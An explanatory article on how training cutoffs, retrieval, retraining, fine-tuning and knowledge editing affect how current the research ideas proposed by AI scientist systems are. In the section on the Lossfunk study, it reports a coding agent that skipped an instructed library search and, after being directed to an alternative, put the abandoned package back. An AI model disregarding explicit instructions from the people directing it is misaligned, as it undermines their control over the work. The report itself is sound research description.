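# Frozen training knowledge and literature retrieval in AI scientist systems: why research ideas go stale and what keeps them current

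## What does an AI scientist system know when it proposes an idea?

An AI scientist system is software, built around a large language model, that carries out several stages of research, including choosing what to study. A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly estimating which piece of text is likely to come next. Attempts to automate science are older than language models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts that Adam, a robot scientist of 2004–2009, generated hypotheses in yeast genetics and chose and ran the experiments, but people first had to supply the assays, a search space and a logical model of the organism. The newer systems need much less to start from, sometimes only a topic.

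The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and academic partners, follows the usual sequence in four phases, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026). The system first builds an archive of research directions, each with a title, a rationale and an experiment plan. It then writes and runs the code, drafts a conference-style paper from its notes and plots, and passes the paper to an automated reviewer. In 2025 the team submitted three of the system's papers, hand-picked from a larger output, to blind review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference. One scored above the average acceptance threshold at the workshop, which accepted about 70% of submissions.

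Other papers divide the process differently. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) lists six stages, and *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, extending to posters and videos. The order of the stages matters more than their number. *A Survey of AI Scientists* puts literature review before idea generation, whereas The AI Scientist generates ideas first and then searches the literature to discard those too similar to existing papers.

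Ideation is the stage at which a system proposes its research questions, hypotheses or methods. Out-of-date knowledge does the most damage here because every later stage builds on the idea chosen. Kong and colleagues report that a system called FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours, and at that pace people are unlikely to check whether each paper's question was still worth asking. An idea's value is also hard to judge when the system proposes it, because it depends on experiments that nobody has run yet.

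### The weights and the input

When a model proposes an idea, the information in it can come only from the model's weights and its input. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has set. The knowledge stored in them, which the model can use without looking anything up, is called parametric knowledge. The input consists of the user's request, the developer's instructions and any documents the software has added.

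An experimenter can separate the effects of training knowledge and retrieved literature by controlling what the model receives. *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of scientific ideation across five disciplines, does this with three conditions. In the recall-only condition, the model receives only the names of a discipline and a subfield, and has to propose a hypothesis from its weights. In the static condition, it also receives the titles and abstracts of a fixed set of papers. In the active condition, it receives the subfield's name and a search tool, and has to find its own papers.

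The weights do not change when people use the model. During training, an optimisation procedure repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. After training, the model runs new inputs through these fixed weights. A researcher can paste in a paper published this morning, and the model can discuss it competently, but the paper is no longer available to it once the session ends. *告别知识截止日* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 on Google's research into the problem, makes this point. Some products save notes from earlier sessions and put them back into the input, which leaves the weights unchanged.

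The main obstacle to continually training a model on new text is catastrophic forgetting. Without precautions, further training quickly degrades a finished model's performance on older material. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys the techniques for avoiding this and finds that fundamental challenges remain. Providers instead update their models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). *TFGN* (2026) estimates that updating a flagship model can mean training it on about a trillion more tokens (pieces of words). Between updates, the model's weights contain nothing about recent work.

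The training cutoff is the date at which the developer says the training data ends, and papers that appear after it are post-cutoff literature. *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) records a physicist and an AI model working through the design of a particle detector. When the physicist brought up recent results from a workshop on a rival collider project, the model could not access or verify them, and its reply acknowledged this. The gap came up because the physicist knew about the workshop. An AI scientist system running overnight has no one to mention such results, and nothing in its weights indicates which results are missing.

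### Three kinds of stale idea

An idea is stale if it repeats newer published work, rests on a superseded method or baseline, or overlooks an opening that recent work created. An invented case from machine learning shows how an idea can fail in one of these ways but not the others.

As a language model reads a long document, it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows with the document and can fill a computer's memory. Suppose that in December 2026 someone asks an AI scientist system for ideas on shrinking the cache, and that the training data of the system's language model ends in January 2026.

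The system might propose training a small network to predict which cache entries the model will use later, and deleting the rest. A university group published exactly this method in May. The experiments may well work, but the system will report a replication as a discovery.

Or the system might propose an adjustment to R, the deletion rule with the best results in its training data. The adjustment should save 5% more memory than R. In June, however, a different group showed that compressing the entries uses half as much memory as R at the same accuracy. Nobody has published the adjustment, so the idea is strictly new, but it is close to pointless because compression has superseded R, which is both the method it builds on and the baseline it is meant to beat.

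Finally, suppose that in August a laboratory measured how each layer of a model uses its cache and found that half the layers barely use it on long documents. Anyone who had read that paper would want to try removing the cache from those layers and to check whether the pattern holds for computer code as well as prose. The system proposes neither. This is a missed opening, and it's an odd error because every idea the system did propose could be sound, and the fault is that these two are missing.

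These cases need different remedies. A literature search after ideation, like The AI Scientist's filter, can catch the duplicate because the matching paper is already published. The adjustment to R would probably pass, because no paper resembles it closely enough. The search can't catch a missed opening, because there is no proposal to check. In the last two cases, the model must be given the newer papers before it writes.

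### How retrieval puts papers into the input

The standard way to supply a model with documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant ones and places them in the model's input before it writes.

1. Prepare the documents. The software splits each one into passages, or takes a short stand-in for the whole. For research papers the stand-in is often the title and abstract.
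2. Embed them. A separate neural network, the embedding model, turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers (typically hundreds or thousands of them). Its training makes texts with similar meanings land close together. The software stores the vectors.
3. Embed the query, here the research topic, with the same or a matching network.
4. Compare the query's vector with every stored vector. The usual measure is cosine similarity, cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|), the inner product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have an inner product of 24 and lengths of 5 each, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.
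5. Keep the k documents with the highest scores and place their text in the prompt, next to the request for an idea.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible texts, and the software samples from them. If q is the topic and y is the idea, ideation without literature samples from p(y | q), the distribution of ideas given the topic alone. Ideation with literature samples from p(y | q, D), where D is the literature set, the papers given to the model together as context for one round of ideation.

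*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) divides idea generation into two steps. In the first, D ~ R(· | q, P), a retrieval strategy R (unrelated to the deletion rule above) selects a set of papers D from a pool P for a topic q. In the second, y ~ p_θ(· | I(q, D)), a model with weights θ generates the output y from an instruction template I that combines the topic and papers. The baseline without literature uses the same expression with D empty. θ is the same in both cases, so retrieval changes the model's input but leaves its weights frozen.

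In one of the strategies that Wang and colleagues compare, the software ranks papers by semantic similarity and then randomly samples eight from the top hundred. Two runs on the same topic can therefore differ because the software sampled different papers, or because the model generated different ideas from the same papers.

### A worked example

In the cache example, suppose the pool P holds only the three post-cutoff papers, q is "reduce the memory a language model needs for long documents", and the similarities are as follows.

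| Paper | Content | Similarity to q |
|---|---|---|
| A (May) | Learned deletion of cache entries | 0.83 |
| B (June) | Compression of cache entries | 0.76 |
| C (August) | Which layers use their cache | 0.58 |

With k = 2, the software keeps A and B, so D = {A, B}, and the model draws its idea from p(y | q, {A, B}). Suppose, using invented figures, that the learned-deletion idea had a probability of 0.30 without literature and 0.05 with paper A in the prompt. A hundred draws would then produce about five duplicates instead of about thirty. We would hope for a drop like this, but the probability need not reach zero, because the weights that favoured the idea have not changed. Paper B also gives the model a better baseline than rule R.

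The search doesn't return paper C, so the model misses the opening that paper created. Paper C's abstract is about layers and measurements and barely mentions saving memory, so it scores lowest on similarity to a query about saving memory. Setting k to 3 would fix this toy case, but real pools are larger. Wang and colleagues, for example, retrieve from 24,836 papers and give the model eight. Similarity to the topic is a sensible guide to which papers an idea might duplicate, but a poorer guide to which papers make a new idea possible.

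The pool can also be out of date. If it is a stored copy of the literature built in February, it contains none of A, B or C. Even an up-to-date pool can yield old papers. *How Far Are AI Scientists from Changing the World?* (Xie, Weng and colleagues, 2025) relays a criticism that literature search in these systems still relies heavily on keyword matching, which often returns classic but possibly outdated work. In the cache example, a much-cited paper on rule R could crowd out paper B, and retrieval itself would then supply the superseded method.

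### Where RAG came from

RAG began as a method for answering factual questions. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined a language model of 400 million weights, which they called the parametric memory, to an index of Wikipedia, the non-parametric memory. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and ranked them by the inner product of the question and passage vectors, without dividing by the vectors' lengths as cosine similarity does. In one version, the model scored an answer y to a question x separately for each retrieved passage z, rather than reading all the passages in one prompt. The system then summed the scores, weighting each by the retriever's confidence in the passage: p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

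In one experiment, they built two indexes from Wikipedia, one as it stood in December 2016 and the other in December 2018. They then asked the same model who held each of 82 world leaders' offices that had changed hands between those dates. With the 2016 index, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 index, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% in one pairing and 4% in the other. Swapping the index therefore updated the model's answers without any retraining.

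That is good evidence that the input can override the weights, at least for questions like who is president of Peru, which have one right answer that a single passage can contain. The model has to form a research idea by combining what it has read with what it learned in training, because no passage contains the idea. The weights contributed even in the 2020 system. On one set of questions, when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, it was still right 11.8% of the time.

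Two extensions change where D comes from. With live access, the system queries a scholarly database or the web at the time of use, so the pool is as current as the database and the model can choose its own search terms. A knowledge graph, a database of entities such as concepts or papers joined by labelled relations, lets the software follow links from the topic to work that similarity alone would rank low. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented path from unreliable reasoning in language models to research on causality.

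## How old is a model's knowledge, and can newer training keep it current?

A model's knowledge is already months old at release because developers stop collecting data well before they finish training and testing. After this lag between training cutoff and release, the knowledge keeps getting older for as long as people use the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of developer documentation, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the launch to 3 September. Anthropic's similar pages, *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*, give both the cutoff and launch dates. The cutoff for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, and the table uses the card dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* as release dates for Google's models. Gemma 4 is an open-weight Google model, meaning that anyone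 can download its weights. Melious, a company that hosts it, lists its cutoff as January 2025. The table includes GPT-4 for historical comparison, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) dates the end of most of its training data to September 2021.

Where a developer gives only a month, the table counts from the end of that month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Lag (months) | Age on 5 December 2026 (months) |
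|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | 14 March 2023 | 17.4 | – |
| Gemma 4 | January 2025 | 2 April 2026 | 14.0 | 22.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4.2 | 10.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 in some domains) | 2 September 2026 | 5.1 (19.0) | 8.2 (22.1) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4.1 | 7.2 |

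The lag between training cutoff and release has fallen by about three quarters for OpenAI's flagship since GPT-4, and Fable 5.1's is even shorter. But the decline hasn't been steady across the industry. According to dates collected in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025, less than four months after its stated cutoff, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B came out that August, about a year after its own.

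Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's on 13 October. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists prices and benchmark scores but no cutoff. A stronger model is not necessarily more current. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives the same date, January 2026, for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A laboratory that moved its AI scientist system from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 would have gained better reasoning but no knowledge of newer papers from training.

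### How many papers seven months amounts to

arXiv, the server where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighbouring fields post papers, usually before peer review, gives a rough measure of what a model has missed. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported 40,363 submissions for September 2026, about double the monthly figure of two years earlier. Times Higher Education (November 2026), in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, reported 42,152 for October.

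GPT-6 Astra's data ends on 30 April, and about 275,000 submissions followed between then and the end of November. This estimate uses the reported figures for September and October and assumes that November matched October. The earlier months are estimated from the growth rate, since doubling in two years means growth of about 2.9% a month. Counting back from September at that rate gives roughly 36,000 submissions in May and 39,000 in August, or 150,000 for the four months from May to August.

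Most of these papers are irrelevant to any given research topic, and arXiv's cap on submissions suggests that quality has slipped. But a subfield that accounts for one paper in a thousand would still have gained about 275 papers, and an AI scientist system that relies only on its weights could duplicate the work in any of them.

The lag between training cutoff and release fell by three quarters from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, but the number of arXiv papers posted during that lag fell by only about 40%, because publishing grew. arXiv received roughly 15,000 papers a month in 2022, so about 260,000 appeared between GPT-4's cutoff and its release. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was about 150,000.

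### Why the stated cutoff flatters the model

A model's stated cutoff is the date of its newest training data, and most of the data is older. Its effective cutoff is the date up to which tests show that it knows a given kind of material. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and measured the effective cutoffs of open models of the time.

They used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens it is

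perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/8, the perplexity is 8. Familiar wording gets a lower score.

Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They computed the perplexity of the first 512 tokens of each version, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% in each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, because the model predicted the text from that month best.

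Three models trained on the Pile dataset had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the same month the Pile's builders copied Wikipedia. RedPajama's developers included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data for the cause. RedPajama also contained several large web crawls, and a crawl made in 2023 picks up many pages with text from years earlier. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, so the old versions appeared many times and the newest one about once. The Pile's builders had avoided this problem by including their copy of Wikipedia three times. A model trained on a deduplicated Pile had an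 earlier effective cutoff than one trained on the original.

Researchers rarely rewrite published papers the way editors rewrite Wikipedia pages, so this result doesn't carry over directly to research, but a related bias probably applies. A three-year-old method appears in follow-up papers, surveys, tutorials and code, whereas a method published in the last month before the cutoff may appear in only one paper. The training data covers those last months thinly because people are still writing about them when the developer stops collecting data.

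Anthropic's figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 fit this account. The model's training data runs to July 2025, but its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive, is February 2025. The last five months of its data therefore fall outside the reliable period. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. I would be surprised if the model knew June's papers as well as January's, so I would treat that date as an upper limit on its reliable knowledge.

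Google is more open about the unevenness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash includes the same warning. Neither warning names the domains, which someone building an AI scientist system would most want to know.

### Finding the cutoff by asking questions

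Perplexity requires access to a model's token probabilities, which companies often withhold. Pęzik and colleagues needed only the model's answers. They used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021–2025, then hand-picked 1,713 (about seven per week) whose answers nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. A second language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its grades closely matched those of two human annotators.

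The scores should drop at the point where the training data ends. To locate the drop, Pęzik and colleagues used changepoint detection, which splits the series of scores into segments so as to minimise

(total cost of the segments) + β × (number of splits).

A segment's cost measures how far its scores are from their mean, and β is a penalty on each split, which discourages needless ones. Suppose eight questions in date order score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the cost is the sum of squared distances from the segment's mean. As one segment, the scores have a mean of 1 and a cost of 6. Splitting after the fourth score gives means of 1.75 and 0.25 and a total cost of 1.5. The split lowers the cost by 4.5, so the method keeps it if β is below 4.5.

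These are some of the results, along with the date each model gave when asked for its own cutoff.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
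| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

GPT-OSS-120B has the largest gap, with knowledge that fades ten months before its stated cutoff. It also declined only 32% of questions about the period after that, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95%. An AI scientist system built on a model like GPT-OSS-120B would get confident statements about a period the model has little knowledge of.

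Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early drops, like Claude Sonnet 4's in February 2023, may reflect separate phases of training. I doubt this, because in their full results eleven models from nine developers show a drop on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a training phase in the same week. A change in the difficulty of the questions or in the web data that all the companies collect would also produce this pattern. The later drops are better evidence of real cutoffs because they vary from model to model, as real cutoffs should.

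The test probably overestimates how current a model's knowledge of research is. Each question came from a news story that about ten outlets had reported, so the training data contained many accounts of it. Few papers get that much coverage. A model that can name the winner of a tennis match from the last month of its training data may have no usable knowledge of a chemistry paper published the same week.

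The third column of the table shows why software shouldn't ask a model for its cutoff. Training text written before the model existed can't contain the right answer, so the model has to get it from later training or from its instructions. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, which is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. GPT-OSS-120B may have learned this date from ChatGPT's answers, which are common on the web. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) relays a warning from the maintainers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, that these self-reports are unreliable.

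Starting a literature search a year or more before the model's stated cutoff adds little work and closes most of the gap between that date and the point where the model's knowledge actually ends. With GPT-OSS-120B, a search limited to papers published after the stated cutoff would miss the ten months between September 2023 and July 2024, which the weights don't cover either.

### Full retraining

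The most thorough way to update a model is to retrain it, or train a successor, on data that includes newer papers. Only the developer can do this for a closed model. Anthropic's cutoff dates advanced in jumps of one to five months, from August 2025 for Opus 4.6 to January 2026 for Opus 4.7, May 2026 for Opus 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1.

A standard estimate of the computation needed for training is 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights in use and D is the number of training tokens. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The 275,000 arXiv papers missing from GPT-6 Astra's training data contain about 4 billion tokens, assuming 15,000 tokens each. Training the hypothetical model on a single pass over only those papers would take around 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/2,000 of the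 computation needed to train it from scratch.

Catastrophic forgetting, rather than computation, is one obstacle to training an existing model on the new papers every month. The other is the risk that the model learns little from them.

### Continual pretraining

Continual pretraining resumes the original training on newer text, with the model still predicting the next token. Developers usually limit forgetting through replay, which means mixing some of the old text with the new. If α is the share of old text, training in effect minimises (1 − α) × (error on new text) + α × (error on old text). A larger α protects old knowledge but leaves less training for new knowledge.

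Forgetting was still an active research problem in October 2026, when Google Research (2026) published work on helping language models retain knowledge through continual learning. Replay of old text considerably reduces it, however. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on a sequence of 114 web crawls spanning more than a decade. With replay and a suitable schedule for the size of the weight updates, these models predicted unseen text about as well as models retrained from scratch, with 2.6 times less computation. The best amount of replay depended on the material, as replay was essential for general web text but less so for some specialised domains. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024) had reported a similar result for a 10-billion-weight model, which needed only 5% old text when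 the new data resembled the old.

These studies mostly judge a model by its average error over large amounts of text, and a model can do well on that measure without recalling a particular new paper. Google Research argued in July 2026 that recall is the bottleneck for facts in a model's weights, meaning that a model often stores a fact but fails to produce it. When a model is generating research ideas, failing to recall a paper is as bad as never having been trained on it.

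Continued training can also change how a model responds to questions beyond its knowledge. Pęzik and colleagues compared a 24-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral with a Polish version that had gone through continual pretraining. The original declined nearly every question about 2025. The Polish version tended to answer, and 81% of its responses to 252 questions about events after its own cutoff scored zero. The two models also differ in their later training as chat assistants, so continual pretraining may not be the cause. Even so, anyone who updates a model this way should check that it still declines when it doesn't know.

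### Fine-tuning on new papers

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset, and a research group can afford it. One common technique, low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The group needs a model that permits fine-tuning, which OpenAI lists as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra.

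The clearest comparison of further training with retrieval is *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023). It tested three small models on 910 multiple-choice questions, written from Wikipedia articles, about events after the models' cutoffs. The models were given the articles either through retrieval or by further training on the text. Mistral 7B, the best known of the three, scored as follows:

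| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No new information | 48% |
| Fine-tuned on the articles | 50% |
| Fine-tuned on the articles and ten paraphrases | 59% |
| Retrieval, original weights | 88% |
| Retrieval, weights fine-tuned with paraphrases | 83% |

Training on the articles themselves barely helped. Rewording each passage ten times helped more, which fits the explanation given above for thinly covered months, that a model must be trained on a fact in several forms before it can use it. Retrieval did far better than either, and adding fine-tuning to it made the results slightly worse. The models had only 7 billion weights, and larger ones learn more from each example, so the gap between training and retrieval may have narrowed. I would be surprised if it had closed, because with retrieval the model doesn't have to remember the fact.

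Fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts can also make it less accurate. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model on a mixture of questions it could already answer and questions that required new facts. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to questions it had previously got right. Stopping the training early avoided most of this decline in accuracy but left most of the new facts unlearned.

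### Knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes a single fact by calculating an adjustment to the weights directly. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat one layer of the network as a memory that turns a key vector k, representing a subject such as Peru, into a value vector v, representing what the model associates with it. The layer does this by multiplying k by a weight matrix W. To store a new value v* for the key k*, ROME replaces W with

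W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*),

where C is a matrix estimated from many other keys. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The role of C is to keep the change small for the other keys, so that an edit about Peru's president leaves Chile's alone. The calculation takes seconds or minutes on one processor, which makes editing by far the cheapest of these methods.

Editing one fact in a model should also change its answers about related facts. If someone edits a model to store that one person is another's son, for example, its answers about his siblings should change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested 5,000 edits for such effects and found that editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead worked best. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model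 Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found a further problem when they applied one edit after another to the same model. It slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, and then broke down abruptly.

Research papers also suit this method poorly. In the cache example, an editor could change the model's answer to "which method saves the most memory?" from rule R to compression. But the June paper also contains an experimental design, a list of failures and reasons why compression works, and these are at least as useful to a system generating new ideas as the name of the best method.

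### What newer weights could still add

In these direct comparisons, putting the new information in the prompt beat putting it in the weights. But they all tested factual recall, and ideation may draw on more than that. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's input to 922,000 tokens, or about 61 papers of 15,000 tokens each. The model's weights carry traces of millions of documents, which may shape its judgement about which problems are tractable or which results seem too good to be true. A new round of training might give the model that kind of background for the 275,000 papers since April, which retrieval can't do.

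For now, a research group can get more current background knowledge by switching to a model with a later effective cutoff whenever a developer releases one. For any specific paper from the past several months, the group has to rely on information in the prompt.

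## Why do systems fall back on old knowledge even when told of newer work?

A model given a new paper or a current manual in its prompt may still rely on what it learned in training. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports this from four attempts at the research lab Lossfunk to have language models take a machine learning idea all the way to a finished paper.

Their system had six agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. The agents generated ideas, turned them into hypotheses, planned experiments, evaluated results, revised failed projects and outlined papers. All six ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. Three of the four ideas failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper on why a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get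 around a model's safety training) doesn't work. Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this one.

Trehan and Chopra list six recurring failures, beginning with a bias toward training data. Claude Code kept using an outdated command for making files available on Modal, the cloud service that ran the experiments, although its instructions covered the current one. It also loaded a safety benchmark's data in the usual two-column format and overlooked a separate field containing part of each test case. The bias appeared in the successful project and in two of the failed ones, so it can't be the whole reason projects failed.

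### From a current instruction to an outdated experiment

In the clearest case, the system combined ideas from two 2025 papers on coordination between AI players. It proposed training AI players of the card game Hanabi to adapt to unfamiliar partners' signalling conventions. Testing this required software that simulates the game.

1. The instructions told the coding agent to search for the most recent version of the library.
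2. The agent skipped the search and installed version 0.5.2 of hanabi-learning-env, a DeepMind package that nobody maintains any more.
3. The setup failed repeatedly, and the agent received instructions to use an alternative.
4. The agent switched to the alternative. When an unrelated error came up later, it blamed the new import and put the old package back.

The plan for testing a 2025 idea therefore depended on abandoned software, and the project ended at this stage. A search would have fixed step 2, where the agent had no current information, but not step 4, where it was already using the right library. The training data probably contained many programs with the old import and few with the new one, which would have made the agent likely to blame the unfamiliar line when something broke.

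Another of their examples is weaker. The agent had to rebuild Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method that served as a baseline, in line with modern practice. It moved the code from the TensorFlow framework to PyTorch and introduced so many errors that the baseline performed 95% below published benchmarks. Trehan and Chopra attribute the switch to training data, but PyTorch is a reasonable choice for an agent told to follow modern practice. The agent's reference to DreamerV2 in its log is more relevant, because DreamerV3 had been out since 2023. Even with working code, the experiment would have compared the idea with an outdated baseline.

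The bias may also affect which ideas a system chooses. Trehan and Chopra report that the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked with GPT-5 Pro in 2025, observed that models were too confident in existing methods. Mathematicians rarely write down why an obvious strategy fails, so the training data contains few such accounts.

Trehan and Chopra advise keeping ideas abstract at first and adding datasets, metrics and libraries later, when the agent has current documentation. They argue that details chosen early tie the later stages to older methods. In the cache example, the system would propose shrinking the cache and choose its baseline after reading the June paper, instead of writing rule R into the plan. This can't help when the idea is a change to R, because the old method is then part of the proposal.

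The study doesn't establish that the advice works. It covers only four ideas and has no ablations, which are comparisons that change one part of the system at a time. The researchers identified the failures by observation and didn't measure how often each occurred. Even after they moved the technical details to later stages, the coding agent went back to old libraries when it met an error.

### When the input contradicts the weights

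A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between a model's input and the knowledge stored in its weights. To study these conflicts, researchers usually ask a model a factual question, ask it again alongside a document that gives a different answer, and count how often the model follows the document.

Early studies differed widely on how often models keep their trained answer when a passage contradicts it. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the passages. After a name swap, the other details in the text still fit the original name, which gives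 the model evidence against the new one.

Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. The subjects ranged from obscure to famous, as measured by Wikipedia page views, a proxy for how often a subject appears in training data. In one condition, one sentence with a wrong answer came before the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's answer, and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model followed the document.

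| Model | Document alone, famous subjects | After the model's own answer, obscure subjects | After the model's own answer, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

DeepSeek V3's figures after its own answer are low partly because a quarter of its replies matched neither the document nor its memory.

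Jeripity Venkata fitted the effect of fame with a logistic regression,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + β ln(v + 1),

where p is the probability of following the document, v is the number of page views, and a and β are fitted constants. For Claude, β was −0.391, so ten times as many views multiplies the odds of following the document by about 10^−0.391, or 0.41. Suppose the model follows a document about an obscure subject 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. For a subject with ten times the views, the odds fall to 7.7 to 1, or 89%. With a hundred times the views, they fall to about 3.1 to 1, or 76%.

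Training data covers an established research method many times, as it does a famous subject. An agent's input also fills up with its own earlier plans and programs, which may act like the earlier answer in this experiment. That would help explain the return to the old Hanabi package, though nobody has tested this explanation on research agents.

Instructions had an even larger effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it essentially every time. When told to use their own knowledge, the three closed models still followed the document in 6–12% of cases, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. The Lossfunk agents, by contrast, disregarded explicit instructions. Length may contribute to the difference, since those agents worked through long projects, whereas Jeripity Venkata's documents were one sentence long. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that the reasoning model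 DeepSeek-R1 readily put the prompt ahead of its memory, but behaved erratically when the input or its own reasoning grew too long.

The documents in Jeripity Venkata's experiment were false, so a model was right to keep its trained answer, but doing the same with literature published after its training cutoff is a mistake. A model often can't tell from the text alone whether a contradiction is an error or an update, which limits how far developers can train it to resist errors and accept updates.

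Questions about the best current method may be especially prone to conflict between training knowledge and retrieved documents. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents were least able to override facts that change over time or are disputed, and that these traits predicted resistance better than popularity did. The training data contains several successive answers to "which method saves the most memory?", each correct when it was written. Jeripity Venkata found no comparable effect for subjects with frequently edited Wikidata entries, but the sample was mostly stable facts such as film directors.

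### Repeating a new result and reasoning with it

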